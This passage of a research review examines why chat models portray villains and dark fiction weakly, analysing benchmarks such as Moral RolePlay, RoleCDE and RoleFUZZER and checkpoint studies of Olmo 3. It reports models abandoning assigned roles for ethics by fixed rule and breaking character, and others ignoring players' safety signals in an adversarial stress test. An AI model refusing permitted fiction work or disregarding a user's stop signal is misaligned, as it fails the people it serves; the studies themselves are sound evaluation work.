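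Comparing characters who share a trait gives Yi and colleagues a better argument from the same figures. This removes some of the differences between traits, and the penalty still tends to rise as morality falls. Among impulsive characters, it was 3.02 for those who are flawed but good, 3.19 for egoists and 3.25 for villains. Among resilient characters, it rose from 2.93 for paragons to 3.22 for egoists. Moral level therefore seems to have its own effect, though the comparison doesn't show what causes it.

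The number of traits the test gives each character may explain some of the final drop in scores, from egoists to villains. Villains have 6.8 traits on average and paragons 6.2, so the judge has more to find fault with in a villain. Trait counts can't explain the larger drop before that, down to egoists, because egoists have the fewest traits, at 6.0.

Yi and colleagues also argue that models with strong safety training, such as Anthropic's Claude family, play villains disproportionately badly. Part of their leaderboard is below.

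| Place | Model | Villain score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM-4.6 | 2.96 |
| 2 | DeepSeek-V3.1, with reasoning | 2.82 |
| 3 | Kimi K2 | 2.79 |
| 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.75 |
| 10 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.56 |
| 14 | Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning | 2.53 |
| 16 | Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.48 |
| 17 | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.41 |
| 18 | Qwen3-Max | 2.33 |

The Claude models score in the lower half, but the two lowest scores belong to DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Max, which Yi and colleagues don't single out for strict safety training. The exact order means little, because only 0.17 points separate eighth place from sixteenth. Turning off reasoning also raises Qwen3-Max's score from 2.33 to 2.48, which would tie it with Claude Opus 4.1.

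Some models play every character badly, so comparing each model's villain score with its own paragon score is a fairer test of whether it is disproportionately bad at villains. Yi and colleagues report both scores for seven models. Averaged over answers with and without reasoning, both Claude models score about 0.7 points lower on villains than on paragons. Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM-4.5 score between 0.5 and 0.65 lower. This supports the claim about Claude better than the leaderboard does. But Grok 4 Fast's score drops slightly more than either Claude model's, so a large drop doesn't reliably identify a cautious model.

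Yi and colleagues also compare the models' villain scores with their standing on Arena, a public ranking of chat models based on users' votes between pairs of answers. GLM-4.6 was tenth on Arena and first as a villain, while Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning tied for first on Arena and came fourteenth as a villain. Across all 18 entries, the rank correlation between the two scores is almost exactly zero. Yi and colleagues take this as a sign that the skills behind helpful conversation may conflict with those needed to play villains. But success on Arena may simply be a poor guide to acting. Conflicting skills would produce a negative correlation, and Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning was no better than average as a paragon either, at 3.20.

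Yi and colleagues tested no base model, which is the largest gap in the argument. All their models had been through post-training, so the scores can't show whether any of them played villains better before it. If the weak-prior account is right, none of them did, and the four averages could still be the same.

### The same gap with other characters and another judge

Jun, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents*, found a similar decline with different materials and narrowed down its causes. They wrote detailed profiles in the same format for 211 characters, 109 from well-known films, dramas and animated series and 102 newly invented. GPT-4o rated each character's morality from 1 to 10, and these ratings split the set almost evenly into moral and immoral characters. Five open models then played the characters in interviews and in 18-turn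 scenes with three characters each. GPT-4o also judged these performances.

All five models did worse with immoral characters. In the scenes, DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged 44.8 when at most one of the three characters was immoral and 35.6 when two or three were. The other four models' averages dropped by 5.9 to 8.4 points. Whether a character was famous or invented made little consistent difference, which makes it less likely that models do badly with villains because they have memorised more about heroes.

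Jun and colleagues also rewrote profiles to reverse a character's morality while keeping personal details such as name and background. Making moral characters immoral lowered Qwen3-235B's score in the scenes by 22.2 points, but making immoral characters moral raised it by only 3.5. One way to read this lopsided result is that a rewritten profile is harder to play whichever way it goes, perhaps because its parts no longer fit together. If e is the effect of morality and c is the cost of rewriting, and both are the same in each direction, then

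e + c = 22.2 and e − c = 3.5

which gives e ≈ 12.8 and c ≈ 9.3. The same calculation for DeepSeek-V3.2 gives an effect of about 10.8. Both estimates are somewhat larger than the gaps between the original moral and immoral casts, so the characters' morality does seem to matter, though less than the 22-point fall suggests.

The models' scores fell most when the immoral part of a profile concerned the character's goals and moral beliefs, and hardly changed when it concerned personality traits such as extraversion. A model can apparently get a blackmailer's manner right but fail to keep him pursuing what he wants. Something similar happened with Maeve, who was supposed to be getting into a tower but ended up in a quarrel.

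A judge that preferred nice characters could produce all these gaps. Jun and colleagues tested this indirectly, using a method that strengthens the immoral parts of a profile while the model writes. The judge then gave immoral characters higher fidelity scores, which is not what we would expect if it preferred nice ones. Human raters also confirmed the main trend.

Jun and colleagues provide some of the evidence about training that Yi and colleagues lack, by comparing versions of OLMo 3.1 from before and after preference optimisation. On character fidelity, immoral casts were 2.4 points behind moral ones before this stage, a difference small enough to be chance, and 9.7 points behind afterwards. This is the best available defence of the suppression account, but it doesn't single out safety training, since preference optimisation rewards many other things and the earlier version had already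 been through supervised fine-tuning. Jun and colleagues add that immoral profiles contain more conflict, manipulation and harm, which may make them harder to play regardless of training.

### What models choose when the role and ethics conflict

A model can speak in a villain's voice and still decide as an assistant would. Lai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *RoleCDE*, tested decisions separately from style. They took 7,957 short character descriptions, had GPT-4o expand each into a full profile, and wrote situations in which something the character wants conflicts with ordinary ethics. With an easy, a medium and a hard version of each, this made 23,871 dilemmas. The model, playing the character, picks one of two options and explains why. A judge sorts the answers into four types:

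- role-following (RF), which takes the character's side without hesitation
- role-compromise (RC), which weighs both sides and takes the character's
- alignment-compromise (AC), which weighs both sides and takes the ethical one
- alignment-following (AF), which takes the ethical side without weighing the character's

The main measure is the share of decisions that go the character's way:

(RF + RC) / (RF + RC + AC + AF)

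Half of the 17 models tested had a share of 38 percent or less, and only five exceeded 50 percent. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest share, at 13 percent, followed by Qwen2.5-72B at 16 percent. GPT-5.1 had 25 percent and DeepSeek-V3 had 51 percent, while GPT-4.1 had the highest share, at 59 percent.

These numbers probably exaggerate how often models abandon a role, because most of the characters aren't villains. One is a trade compliance officer who must decide whether to report a minor violation that would delay an urgent shipment. Lai and colleagues count the unethical choice as the character's side, but reporting violations is a compliance officer's job, so an officer who reports one is hardly out of character. They compare kinds of role for two smaller models, which chose the character's side least often in technical jobs and positions of authority, and most often in family and caring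 roles. We would expect this pattern if models treated professional duties as a serious part of the role.

The difficulty of the dilemma made almost no difference. Lai and colleagues conclude that models apply a fixed rule in favour of ethics instead of weighing each case. In Moral RolePlay, there was also little difference between how well models played egoists and villains, so the size of the conflict seems to matter little once a character's values conflict with the assistant's.

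Comparing the two benchmarks also helps to separate willingness from skill. DeepSeek-V3 took the character's side without hesitation in 43 percent of RoleCDE's dilemmas, more than any other model, but it had the second-lowest villain score in Moral RolePlay. If reluctance were the main obstacle to playing villains, a model this willing to make the unethical choice should have scored higher. Kimi K2, which chose the character's side 56 percent of the time, had the third-highest villain score, so willingness may well help, but it isn't enough. The comparison is rough because the developers may have updated these models between the two tests.

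Models also differ in whether they stay in a villain's role under pressure. For *RoleFUZZER*, Ghate, Saxon and colleagues (2026) had three models play a hostile game character with four rules: stay menacing, stay in character, match the genre's intensity, and respect any signal from the player that the scene has become too much. GPT-5-mini played the users in 240 eight-turn conversations with each model. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character in 73 percent of its conversations. Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B had the opposite problem, ignoring the player's safety signal in 58 and 62 percent of theirs, respectively.

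Ghate and colleagues attribute Claude's behaviour to strong safety training, which fits the low share of role-consistent decisions that Lai and colleagues found for the same model. But Claude's lapses were concentrated in conversations where the player tried to pause the game or talk about it from outside. Claude may have left the role to answer the player, rather than because the character was a villain. The percentages are also far higher than ordinary players would see, because the procedure searches for behaviour that makes a model fail and then tries variations on it.

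Claude models hold a persona consistently when answering a questionnaire. *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* measured how models' answers about moral values changed when they took on different characters. Claude models' answers varied least for any one character, and Grok models' varied most. Larger models within a family changed their answers more from one character to the next. Keeping a character's opinions consistent on a questionnaire is much easier than acting on them in a scene, where a player can interrupt, but the result is good evidence that Claude models can hold at least some personas.

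### One kind of bad person

Villains differ from one another at least as much as heroes do. Psychologists distinguish Machiavellianism (a courtier who flatters his way to the throne), narcissism (a film star who can't bear a rival's success), psychopathy (a killer who feels nothing) and sadism (a guard who enjoys his prisoners' pain). Each of these villains would behave differently in the same situation.

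Nuermaimaiti Wubuli and colleagues tested whether models can tell these traits apart, in a study for the journal *Ethics & Behavior*. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, in the newsletter Beautiful Minds, describes the study, and its writer helped devise the scale used for kind traits. The researchers compared answers to moral dilemmas from 404 people in China with 2,092 answers from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which were told to be, for example, highly Machiavellian. The analysis separates three influences on a person's choices: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for doing nothing. Someone with zero sensitivity to norms ignores whether a rule forbids an act.

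Models told to have dark traits were less sensitive to moral norms, as were people with stronger dark traits. But the models' dark characters showed almost no sensitivity to norms, far less than real people. All four traits also produced practically the same pattern, even though the researchers had explained to the models how the traits differ. In the human sample, only Machiavellianism and sadism lowered sensitivity to norms.

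The scores may look extreme partly because of what they are compared with. People who score high on a Machiavellianism questionnaire are usually ordinary employees with a cynical streak, while a model told to be highly Machiavellian has reason to exaggerate the trait, as an actor would. But exaggerating four different traits should push the types further apart, so it doesn't explain why they came out alike.

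An earlier Chinese study, *When AI "possesses" personality* (Jiao, Li and colleagues, 2025), reached a more positive conclusion about models' range. It used 4,832 observations from GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 and data from 370 people. The models could successfully simulate different levels of good and evil personality, and these levels changed their moral judgments. In both the models and the people, good traits influenced moral judgments more than evil ones did. The two studies are compatible because they measure different abilities, and a model that can vary how wicked a character is may still portray only one kind of wickedness.

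Wubuli and colleagues found that models also turned humanism, faith in humanity and Kantianism, which here means treating people as ends in themselves, into the same generic good person. Safety training could make villains alike if it kept models from working out the details of a cruel or deceitful mind, but it gives them no reason to avoid the differences between kinds of goodness. At least some of the flatness in their villains therefore probably comes from a general weakness at building distinct characters out of abstract traits.

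## How dark fiction changes from base model to chat model

Comparing a chat model's stories with its base model's shows the effect of post-training better than comparing them with human stories, because the two models share an architecture, a size and nearly all of their training text. If the base model's stories were already mild, post-training can't have made them so. Li and colleagues made this comparison in *Narrative Flattening*. They could also see how the stories changed at each stage, because the developers of Olmo 3 publish its intermediate versions.

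### One model at four stages of training

Li and colleagues used four checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3: the base model, and the model after supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning in turn. The three later checkpoints came from the Instruct version, which Ettinger and colleagues trained to give short, direct answers without writing out its reasoning first.

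Each version continued stories from the three human-written collections that Sui and colleagues used to study tension: 3,023 from the *New Yorker*, 230 from Tell Me a Story and 100 from StoryStar. A program cut every story after 40, 60, 80 and 90 percent of its sentences. Each version wrote five continuations from each cut, and the researchers compared them with the author's own text from that point. The shared opening set the subject, as the prompts did in *StoryScope*, so no version could switch to a gentler one.

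A classifier, which is a smaller language model trained to recognise emotions, then gave each sentence the likeliest of 28 labels, such as anger, grief or curiosity. It had originally learned from Reddit comments, so Li and colleagues retrained it on 10,000 sentences of literary prose that GPT-5.5 had labelled. They grouped the labels into families and calculated each family's share of a continuation:

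share of family k = (sentences whose top label belongs to k) / (all sentences)

If a continuation has 40 sentences and the classifier labels six as angry and two as disgusted, its conflict share is 20 percent. These are the average shares for the *New Yorker* stories, in percent. A few other labels, such as pride and amusement, make up the rest.

| Emotion | Human authors | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
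|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20.0 | 46.7 | 10.6 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| Surprise and curiosity | 21.0 | 32.5 | 26.0 | 13.6 | 13.0 |
| Threat and anxiety | 8.0 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 10.2 | 10.3 |
| Sadness and loss | 8.6 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 11.0 | 10.9 |
| Warmth | 6.4 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 5.6 |
| Neutral | 28.7 | 13.2 | 35.0 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, and the finished model wrote well under half as much as they did. Most of the drop came in the first stage of post-training.

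The model's stories became less angry, but they did not become happier than the human-written ones. Threat and sadness rose after the base stage and ended above the human level, while warmth ended slightly below it. Conflict, threat and sadness together made up 28.2 percent of sentences after supervised fine-tuning and 28.9 percent at the end, so the later stages hardly changed total negative emotion. They replaced some of the anger with fear and sorrow, and much of the surprise with neutral narration. Tian and colleagues, by contrast, found GPT-4's synopses cheerful.

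Fear and sorrow can come from a storm or an illness, but anger and disgust are usually directed at someone. So the finished model's characters still suffer, but they seem to clash with each other less. Li and colleagues print a pair of continuations that happens to show this, with more fear in the model's version than in the human author's, but no enemy. In the scene, a snorkeller is drifting happily on the waves. The human author has a bell call the swimmer back to the boat for lunch. The finished model adds a shadow gliding along the sand, and the swimmer freezes, but the silt stirs and the shadow dissolves.

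Supervised fine-tuning affected the ends of stories most. When the fine-tuned model continued a story from the 40 percent mark, conflict and surprise together made up 42.5 percent of its sentences, compared with 42.0 percent in the original text. When it wrote only the last tenth, its share fell to 29.2 percent, while the original text's fell only to 39.5 percent. This drop is consistent with the tidy, predictable endings that other researchers found in chat models' stories. By the end of post-training, the model's share was about 20 percent wherever the continuation began.

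Li and colleagues also measured how evenly a story moves from one subject to the next. They turned each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning, calculated the distance between neighbouring sentences, and divided the standard deviation of these distances by their average. A story that lingers over breakfast and then skips ten years scores higher than one that advances steadily. Human authors scored 0.104, the base model 0.096 and the finished model 0.081. Shuffling the sentences lowered the human score by 0.023 but the finished model's by only 0.005, so sentence order contributed much less to the model's rhythm. An even rhythm leaves less room for a sudden disaster, though it doesn't make a story mild.

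### Whether the base model is really so angry

The base model's 46.7 percent is the experiment's best evidence for the suppression account, but also its least reliable number.

"Conflict" here means anger, annoyance, disapproval and disgust, none of which requires a villain. A couple arguing about housework would score highly, while a murderer who shows no hostility might not score at all. The classifier also makes many mistakes. When Li and colleagues checked it against GPT-5.5's labels, a third of the sentences it marked as conflict belonged in other categories, and it missed nearly half of the real ones. They argue that such errors affect human and machine text equally, and so can only make the differences look smaller. That is reasonable when the two texts are similar, but the base model's text was unlike the human authors'.

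Its sentences were far longer, averaging about 41 words in the *New Yorker* continuations, compared with 16 for the human authors. A longer sentence has more room for an angry phrase, and one such phrase may decide the label. Suppose that every stretch of 16 words has a 20 percent chance of containing one. A 41-word sentence would then contain at least one with probability

1 − (1 − 0.20)^(41/16) ≈ 0.44

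which is close to the base model's 46.7 percent. A model exactly as angry as the human authors could therefore have produced nearly the same result just by writing longer sentences.

The other two collections complicate this explanation. The last column of the table below is a rough count, the average number of sentences multiplied by the conflict share.

| Stories | Writer | Words per sentence | Conflict, % of sentences | Conflict sentences per 1,000 words |
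|---|---|---|---|---|
| *New Yorker* | Human authors | 16 | 20.0 | 12.7 |
| | Base model | 41 | 46.7 | 11.4 |
| | Finished model | 15 | 7.7 | 5.2 |
| Tell Me a Story | Human authors | 12 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| | Base model | 29 | 12.2 | 4.2 |
| | Finished model | 13 | 5.9 | 4.6 |
| StoryStar | Human authors | 12 | 9.9 | 8.4 |
| | Base model | 23 | 9.7 | 4.3 |
| | Finished model | 14 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

The base model also wrote very long sentences for Tell Me a Story, where the same calculation predicts a conflict share of about 26 percent. The actual share was 12.2 percent, so long sentences don't always inflate the figure this much.

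The base model produced more conflict than the human authors only when continuing *New Yorker* stories. In the other two collections, its share of conflict was about the same as theirs. Li and colleagues suggest that the base model overdoes emotion because web text contains too much fiction from emotionally intense genres. But if that explained the extra conflict, the model's continuations of amateur stories should also have been angrier than the originals, and they weren't. The explanation may still hold for surprise and curiosity, which the base model overproduced in all three collections.

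Counting per 1,000 words removes the surplus even for the *New Yorker*. This count has the opposite bias, because a long sentence full of insults counts only once. The true level of conflict probably lies between the two measures. Dividing all the texts into passages of equal length before labelling them would give a fairer comparison.

In all three collections, the finished model wrote between two-fifths and a little over half as much conflict as human authors, whether measured by share of sentences or per 1,000 words. Its sentences are about as long as theirs, so sentence length doesn't explain the shortfall. It is much less certain how much of the shortfall post-training caused, because the two measures disagree about the change from the base model. By share of sentences, conflict roughly halved in both amateur collections. Per 1,000 words, it fell slightly in StoryStar and rose slightly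 in Tell Me a Story.

The cleanest evidence that post-training reduces conflict comes from comparing the supervised fine-tuned model with the preference-optimised one. Both versions received the same instructions, and in the amateur collections they wrote sentences of nearly the same length. Conflict fell from 8.4 to 5.8 percent of sentences in StoryStar and from 8.2 to 6.4 percent in Tell Me a Story, and it also fell per 1,000 words. Jun and colleagues also saw immoral characters fall behind moral ones at the preference optimisation stage in OLMo 3.1. The drops in conflict are modest compared with the 39-point gap between the base model and the finished model on the *New Yorker* stories, but they are much harder to attribute to differences in instructions or sentence length.

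### What the instructions changed

The base model received only the opening of each story. The later versions were also told to act as a fiction writer, keep the author's tone and voice, and bring the story to its conclusion in roughly the number of words the author had used. The first step of the comparison therefore changed both the model and the task. An instruction to finish the story can encourage a model to resolve conflicts that it may leave unresolved when it is only continuing the text.

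To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also gave the base model the instructions, as ordinary text before the opening. On the *New Yorker* stories, the combined share of sentences with conflict or surprise fell from 79.0 to 68.9 percent. The supervised version's share was 36.5 percent, so the instructions account for about a quarter of the total drop from the base model to the supervised version. They had almost no effect on the other two collections, where the base model's share went from 44.6 to 46.2 percent in one and from 37.1 to 37.0 percent in the other.

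Li and colleagues report that the instructions lowered conflict in the *New Yorker* continuations and raised surprise. The two together fell by about ten points, so conflict alone must have fallen by more than ten, but Li and colleagues give no separate figure for it.

The base model also seems to have often strayed from the story when it had only a *New Yorker* opening to work from. A base model continues documents of every kind, and after a passage of fiction it might go on to a review, an advertisement or the next item on a web page. Its continuations averaged 498 words, while the authors' averaged 875, and their style varied about six times as much as the authors' did. But for Tell Me a Story, the base model wrote almost exactly as much as the authors, in a range of styles no wider than theirs.

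The sampling settings could have made the wandering worse. Li and colleagues used a temperature of 1.2, which replaces each token's probability p with p^(1/1.2) and rescales the results, making unlikely words more likely. This probably disrupts a base model more than a chat model, whose probabilities are usually concentrated on fewer words. Still, wandering is unlikely to be the main source of the high scores. Adding the instructions brought the variation in style below the human level, but conflict and surprise still made up more than two-thirds of the sentences.

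### Qwen, Llama and Gemma

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other model families, comparing only the base model and the finished chat model in each. For these families, they report conflict and surprise as a single figure, called affective charge. The table shows this figure as a percentage of sentences for the base model, then the chat model, with the human authors in brackets. The human figures vary because the model families did not all continue the same stories.

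| Model | *New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 79.2 → 20.7 (41.0) | 44.9 → 19.5 (26.5) | 33.4 → 17.3 (23.2) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 67.6 → 38.9 (41.0) | 43.8 → 29.1 (25.4) | 30.0 → 28.6 (22.6) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.4 → 35.3 (37.2) | 58.4 → 55.9 (25.4) | 57.2 → 55.8 (22.6) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.1 → 32.8 (33.1) | 48.0 → 27.9 (25.4) | 46.9 → 24.9 (22.6) |

The figure fell in every case, so the change probably isn't specific to Olmo's training. For the amateur stories, though, both of Llama's drops and Qwen's drop on StoryStar were small enough that they could be due to chance.

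After post-training, only Olmo was far below the human authors. The other three chat models were within about two points of the human figure on the *New Yorker* stories and above it on the amateur stories. For these families, post-training seems to have removed an excess of intense emotion without creating a shortage. These models could still write too little conflict if surprise made up the difference, which separate figures for conflict and surprise would show. Without those figures, the evidence that chat models write less conflict than human authors when continuing a story comes from one model family.

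Li and colleagues consider the objection that post-training simply cuts melodrama and makes the style consistent, as a good editor would. They reply that the finished Olmo model overshot the human level and ended up farther from it than the base model. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, where the base model was 15.5 points below the human level and the finished model was 16.4 points above it. On conflict, the finished model was much closer to the human level, at 12.3 points below it, while the base model was 26.7 points above. The editor comparison fits Qwen, Llama and Gemma fairly well on the *New Yorker* stories.

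Their other reply is more convincing. Professional editors worked on the *New Yorker* stories, yet these still have more conflict and surprise (41 percent) than the two amateur collections (27 and 23 percent). After post-training, Olmo's continuations of the three collections differed by only about three points, whereas an editor would presumably have treated a bitter story about a divorce differently from a light one about a talking dog.

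A human-written opening also limits how far a model can drift, so Li and colleagues expect larger effects when a model writes a story without one. Chat models become very repetitive without an opening. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) asked four chat models for a story with no other instructions, and half of the 20,000 results featured a lighthouse. They did not give the same prompt to a base model.

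### Poems about sleep, and older evidence

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, compared the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model with two chat models made from it, Meta's own version and one that used the Tülu 3 recipe. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four subjects (coffee, sleep, the weather and smartphones). People then compared random pairs of poems on the same subject and, in separate contests, chose the more original, the more pleasant or the one they preferred.

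The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects but never the most pleasant, and readers preferred its poem on one subject. Readers' preferences correlated weakly with pleasantness (0.34) and essentially not at all with originality (−0.08). These correlations are relevant to any training method that learns from human preferences.

The poems about sleep that West and Potts print are clearly darker when they come from the base model than from the chat models, though the paper did not measure darkness. Three of the base model's five poems mention death, dying or hell, and one of these begins "Sleep is a temporary death." None of the chat models' ten poems mentions death, dying or hell, and all five by Meta's chat model begin with "Softly". One of the base model's poems about coffee imagines each drinker adding a drop of poison.

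A four-line poem has no plot, and two sets of poems are a tiny sample. The contests also favour a model with uneven output, because only the best of 15 poems wins. Readers usually ranked the base model's poems low, with a median of 10.5 out of 15 for preference. The result shows that the base model could write striking and sometimes morbid lines, but not that it wrote well on average. *Narrative Flattening* supports the idea that base models have a wider range, since Olmo's five continuations of the same opening differed in style less than half as much after post-training as before it. Of the models tested in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025), a Llama 3.1 base model came closest overall to the stylistic variation of human texts.

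The idea that post-training makes models more positive goes back at least to 2022, when Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that sentiment was "much more positive" after this training than in plain language models. They had the models complete sentences about people of different races and religions, such as one beginning "The Atheist man was very", and used a program to rate how favourable each completion sounded.

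This result often applies to fiction only by analogy. Speaking well of a real group of people is different from giving a story a happy ending, and a model could learn to do the first while still writing convincing murderers. The rating program was also crude. It gave a score near zero to a sentence describing an atheist as sceptical of religious dogma and guided by reason, which many atheists would take as a compliment.

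Early evidence on stories concerns repetition more than mood. *Detecting Mode Collapse in Language Models via Narration* (Hamilton, 2024) collected 4,374 stories from three successive OpenAI models, each with more post-training than the last. The prompts asked for writers from different backgrounds, but stories from the newest model, GPT-3.5, kept repeating the same names and plots. Even the oldest model was already trained to follow instructions, so the study includes no true base model.

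### Calmer stories from a more distressed assistant

Post-training doesn't always make a model's own voice calmer. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied what models write when a user keeps rejecting their answers. Some replies from Gemma, Google's open model, turn into despair and self-reproach. To find out where this comes from, they cut 20 such replies short, reworded the remaining text, and had base and chat versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo continue it. This way, the base models didn't have to respond to a request in chat format.

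The three base models expressed similar amounts of distress, but post-training reduced it in Qwen and OLMo and increased it in Gemma. When a reply to an impossible number puzzle was cut off before any emotion appeared, the Gemma chat model expressed high frustration in 6 percent of its continuations. The Gemma base model did so in 2 percent, and the Qwen and OLMo chat models never did.

In the experiment by Li and colleagues, a smaller Gemma model changed in the opposite direction, and its stories contained much less intense emotion after post-training than before. The two results don't conflict, because the experiments used different sizes of Gemma and measured different emotions. Together they suggest that the emotions a chat model expresses as an assistant are a poor predictor of the emotions it gives its characters.

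## Which part of training removes the darkness

Comparing checkpoints shows when a model's stories change but not why, because every stage of post-training changes many things at once. Li and colleagues list several possible reasons for the flatter fiction. People who compare answers may reward conventional stories, the plain prose of instruction data may carry over into fiction, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may favour conventional structures. They did not vary any of these factors, so their experiment can't show which ones are responsible.

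Three broader explanations for the missing darkness make different predictions. A penalty on harmful content would reduce cruelty and deceit, however common they were before, and have little effect on harmless material. Sharpening, which makes likely outputs more likely, would remove dark plot turns only where they were in the minority, and would also remove other unusual material. If the prior learned in pretraining is weak, the base model should write villains about as badly as the chat model.

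Suppose a user asks for a story about a pirate captain. A model trained to avoid harm might turn him into a kindly smuggler. A sharpened model would write the most typical pirate story it knows, which probably includes a sea battle. A model with a weak prior would try to write a ruthless captain but make him cartoonish, and so would its base model.

### How common villains are in fiction

The source material for Moral RolePlay gives a rough base rate for villains in books. Yi and colleagues had Gemini label 54,591 character portrayals in 23,191 scenes from books. It labeled 2.6 percent as villains, 27.5 percent as egoists, 46.3 percent as flawed but good, and 23.6 percent as moral paragons, so villains appear in at most about 6 percent of the scenes. Gemini rated 47.3 percent of the scenes as negative in tone, so most of the negative scenes have no villain.

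The figure depends heavily on what counts as a villain. Gemini classified many manipulative characters as egoists. *The Rise of Darkness* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a looser definition for RoleBench, a dataset of role-playing dialogue. It found that 21 of 95 characters, or 22 percent, were likely to produce biased or harmful lines. Makers of role-playing datasets may also favour memorable characters, and villains are often memorable.

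The percentage of characters who are villains is a poor measure of how much a plot depends on them. A novel might have 20 characters, one of whom is an arsonist. He is 5 percent of the cast and may appear in only two scenes, but without him there would be no fires, investigation or trial. If every novel were like this one, only 5 percent of characters would be villains, even though every novel would have one.

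Measuring how long each character is present partly solves this problem. Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) did this for 224 films in *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*. They defined antagonists as the characters who mainly oppose the protagonist or drive the central conflict. They used the method to compare male and female characters, so it doesn't yet provide a base rate for villains. Screen time would also miss the arsonist's influence on scenes he isn't in. And under this definition, an antagonist can be a decent person, such as a rival runner.

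The scores in Moral RolePlay don't follow the frequencies of character types in the source scenes, as they should if scarcity made villains hard to play. The models played egoists much worse than paragons, even though egoists are slightly more common. They played villains only slightly worse than egoists, although villains are about a tenth as common. The books that the scenes come from may not resemble the fiction that the models learned from, but scarcity could explain the scores only if egoists were much rarer in the training text than in the books.

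The base model's prior could still be weak because novels often hide what a schemer is thinking until the plan succeeds, so a model may read about thousands of schemers without learning how scheming works. Counting villains could not reveal this weakness. It is a more plausible explanation for poor portrayals of villains than for happy endings, because unhappy endings are not rare in human fiction. They made up almost a quarter of Tian and colleagues' film synopses.

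*Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on chat models' fiction, warns against concluding from their dull stories that the base model is weak. It argues that samples can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, and that the tuning that makes a chatbot suitable for commercial use also makes it boring. The warning is fair, since a chat model's worst villains may tell us little about its base model. But the essay also concludes that the base model must be much better, which doesn't follow, because samples that show a minimum level of ability don't show whether the true level is higher.

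### How a preference for familiar text sharpens a model

Chat models narrow their output in ways unrelated to harm. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) print a model's five answers to a request for a joke about cars. All five are the same joke, about a car that gets a flat tyre from a fork in the road. The researchers attribute this to typicality bias, a tendency to prefer familiar text when answers are otherwise equally good, and show mathematically how such a bias would narrow a model's output.

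Their derivation starts with the reward, the score that training tries to raise. For a prompt x and an answer y, they assume that

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α × log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability the model gave the answer before this training. α is the strength of the preference for familiar text, and ε(x) is noise that affects every answer to the prompt equally.

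Reinforcement learning from human feedback looks for a new model π that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the old one:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities have moved, and β sets the cost of moving them. This problem has a known solution:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

The next step is to put the assumed reward into this solution. The term with α becomes π_ref(y | x) raised to the power α/β, which combines with the π_ref already there. The noise multiplies every answer by the same amount, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The result is

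π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

Any preference for familiar text makes γ greater than 1, which sharpens the model's choice among answers of equal quality.

Zhang and colleagues tested for this preference in 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a general collection of rated answers. Both answers in each pair had the same correctness rating. Raters tended to give a higher helpfulness rating to the answer to which a base model assigned a higher probability, and the estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more probable one 54 to 62 percent of the time. GPT-4 had judged the answers in one of these datasets, so the bias may not be limited to human judges. This is relevant to Olmo 3 because GPT-4.1 did much of the judging for it.

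An illustrative calculation shows how strong the effect on stories could be. Suppose that a base model's plots follow the human film synopses, in which the two unhappy arcs made up 23.9 percent. Treat every story as either unhappy or not, and assume that judges consider both kinds equally good. If γ is 3, the share of unhappy stories becomes

0.239³ / (0.239³ + 0.761³) ≈ 0.03

This is 3 percent, the same as GPT-4's share. The match alone doesn't show whether the cause is a preference for the familiar or a dislike of sad endings, because a suitable γ can produce any share below 23.9 percent, and so can a suitable penalty on unhappy stories. If there is no typicality bias but unhappy stories earn a reward that is lower by d, the formula multiplies their odds by exp(−d/β), and a d of about 2.3β also reduces their share to 3 percent.

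The calculation also uses the films' arcs in place of those that GPT-4's base model writes, which nobody has measured. Putting the arcs into two groups hides the fact that GPT-4's synopses reverse the films' order of Riches to Rags and Rags to Riches. Sharpening alone can't produce that reversal from the films' figures.

A more basic problem is that the formula applies to whole texts, not to categories of text. If a model can write only 100 stories, 24 sad and 76 happy, and each has a probability of 1 percent, cubing those probabilities leaves them equal. 24 percent of its stories will still be sad. Sharpening removes sad stories only if each one is less typical than the happy ones, for example because there are many ways to ruin a character and only a few standard ways to rescue one.

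The estimates of α can't give us a realistic γ for stories either, because Zhang and colleagues fitted them to the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the total for the whole answer. For a story of 500 tokens, an α of 0.57 on the average equals about 0.001 on the total. The sharpening would be very weak unless β were tiny too.

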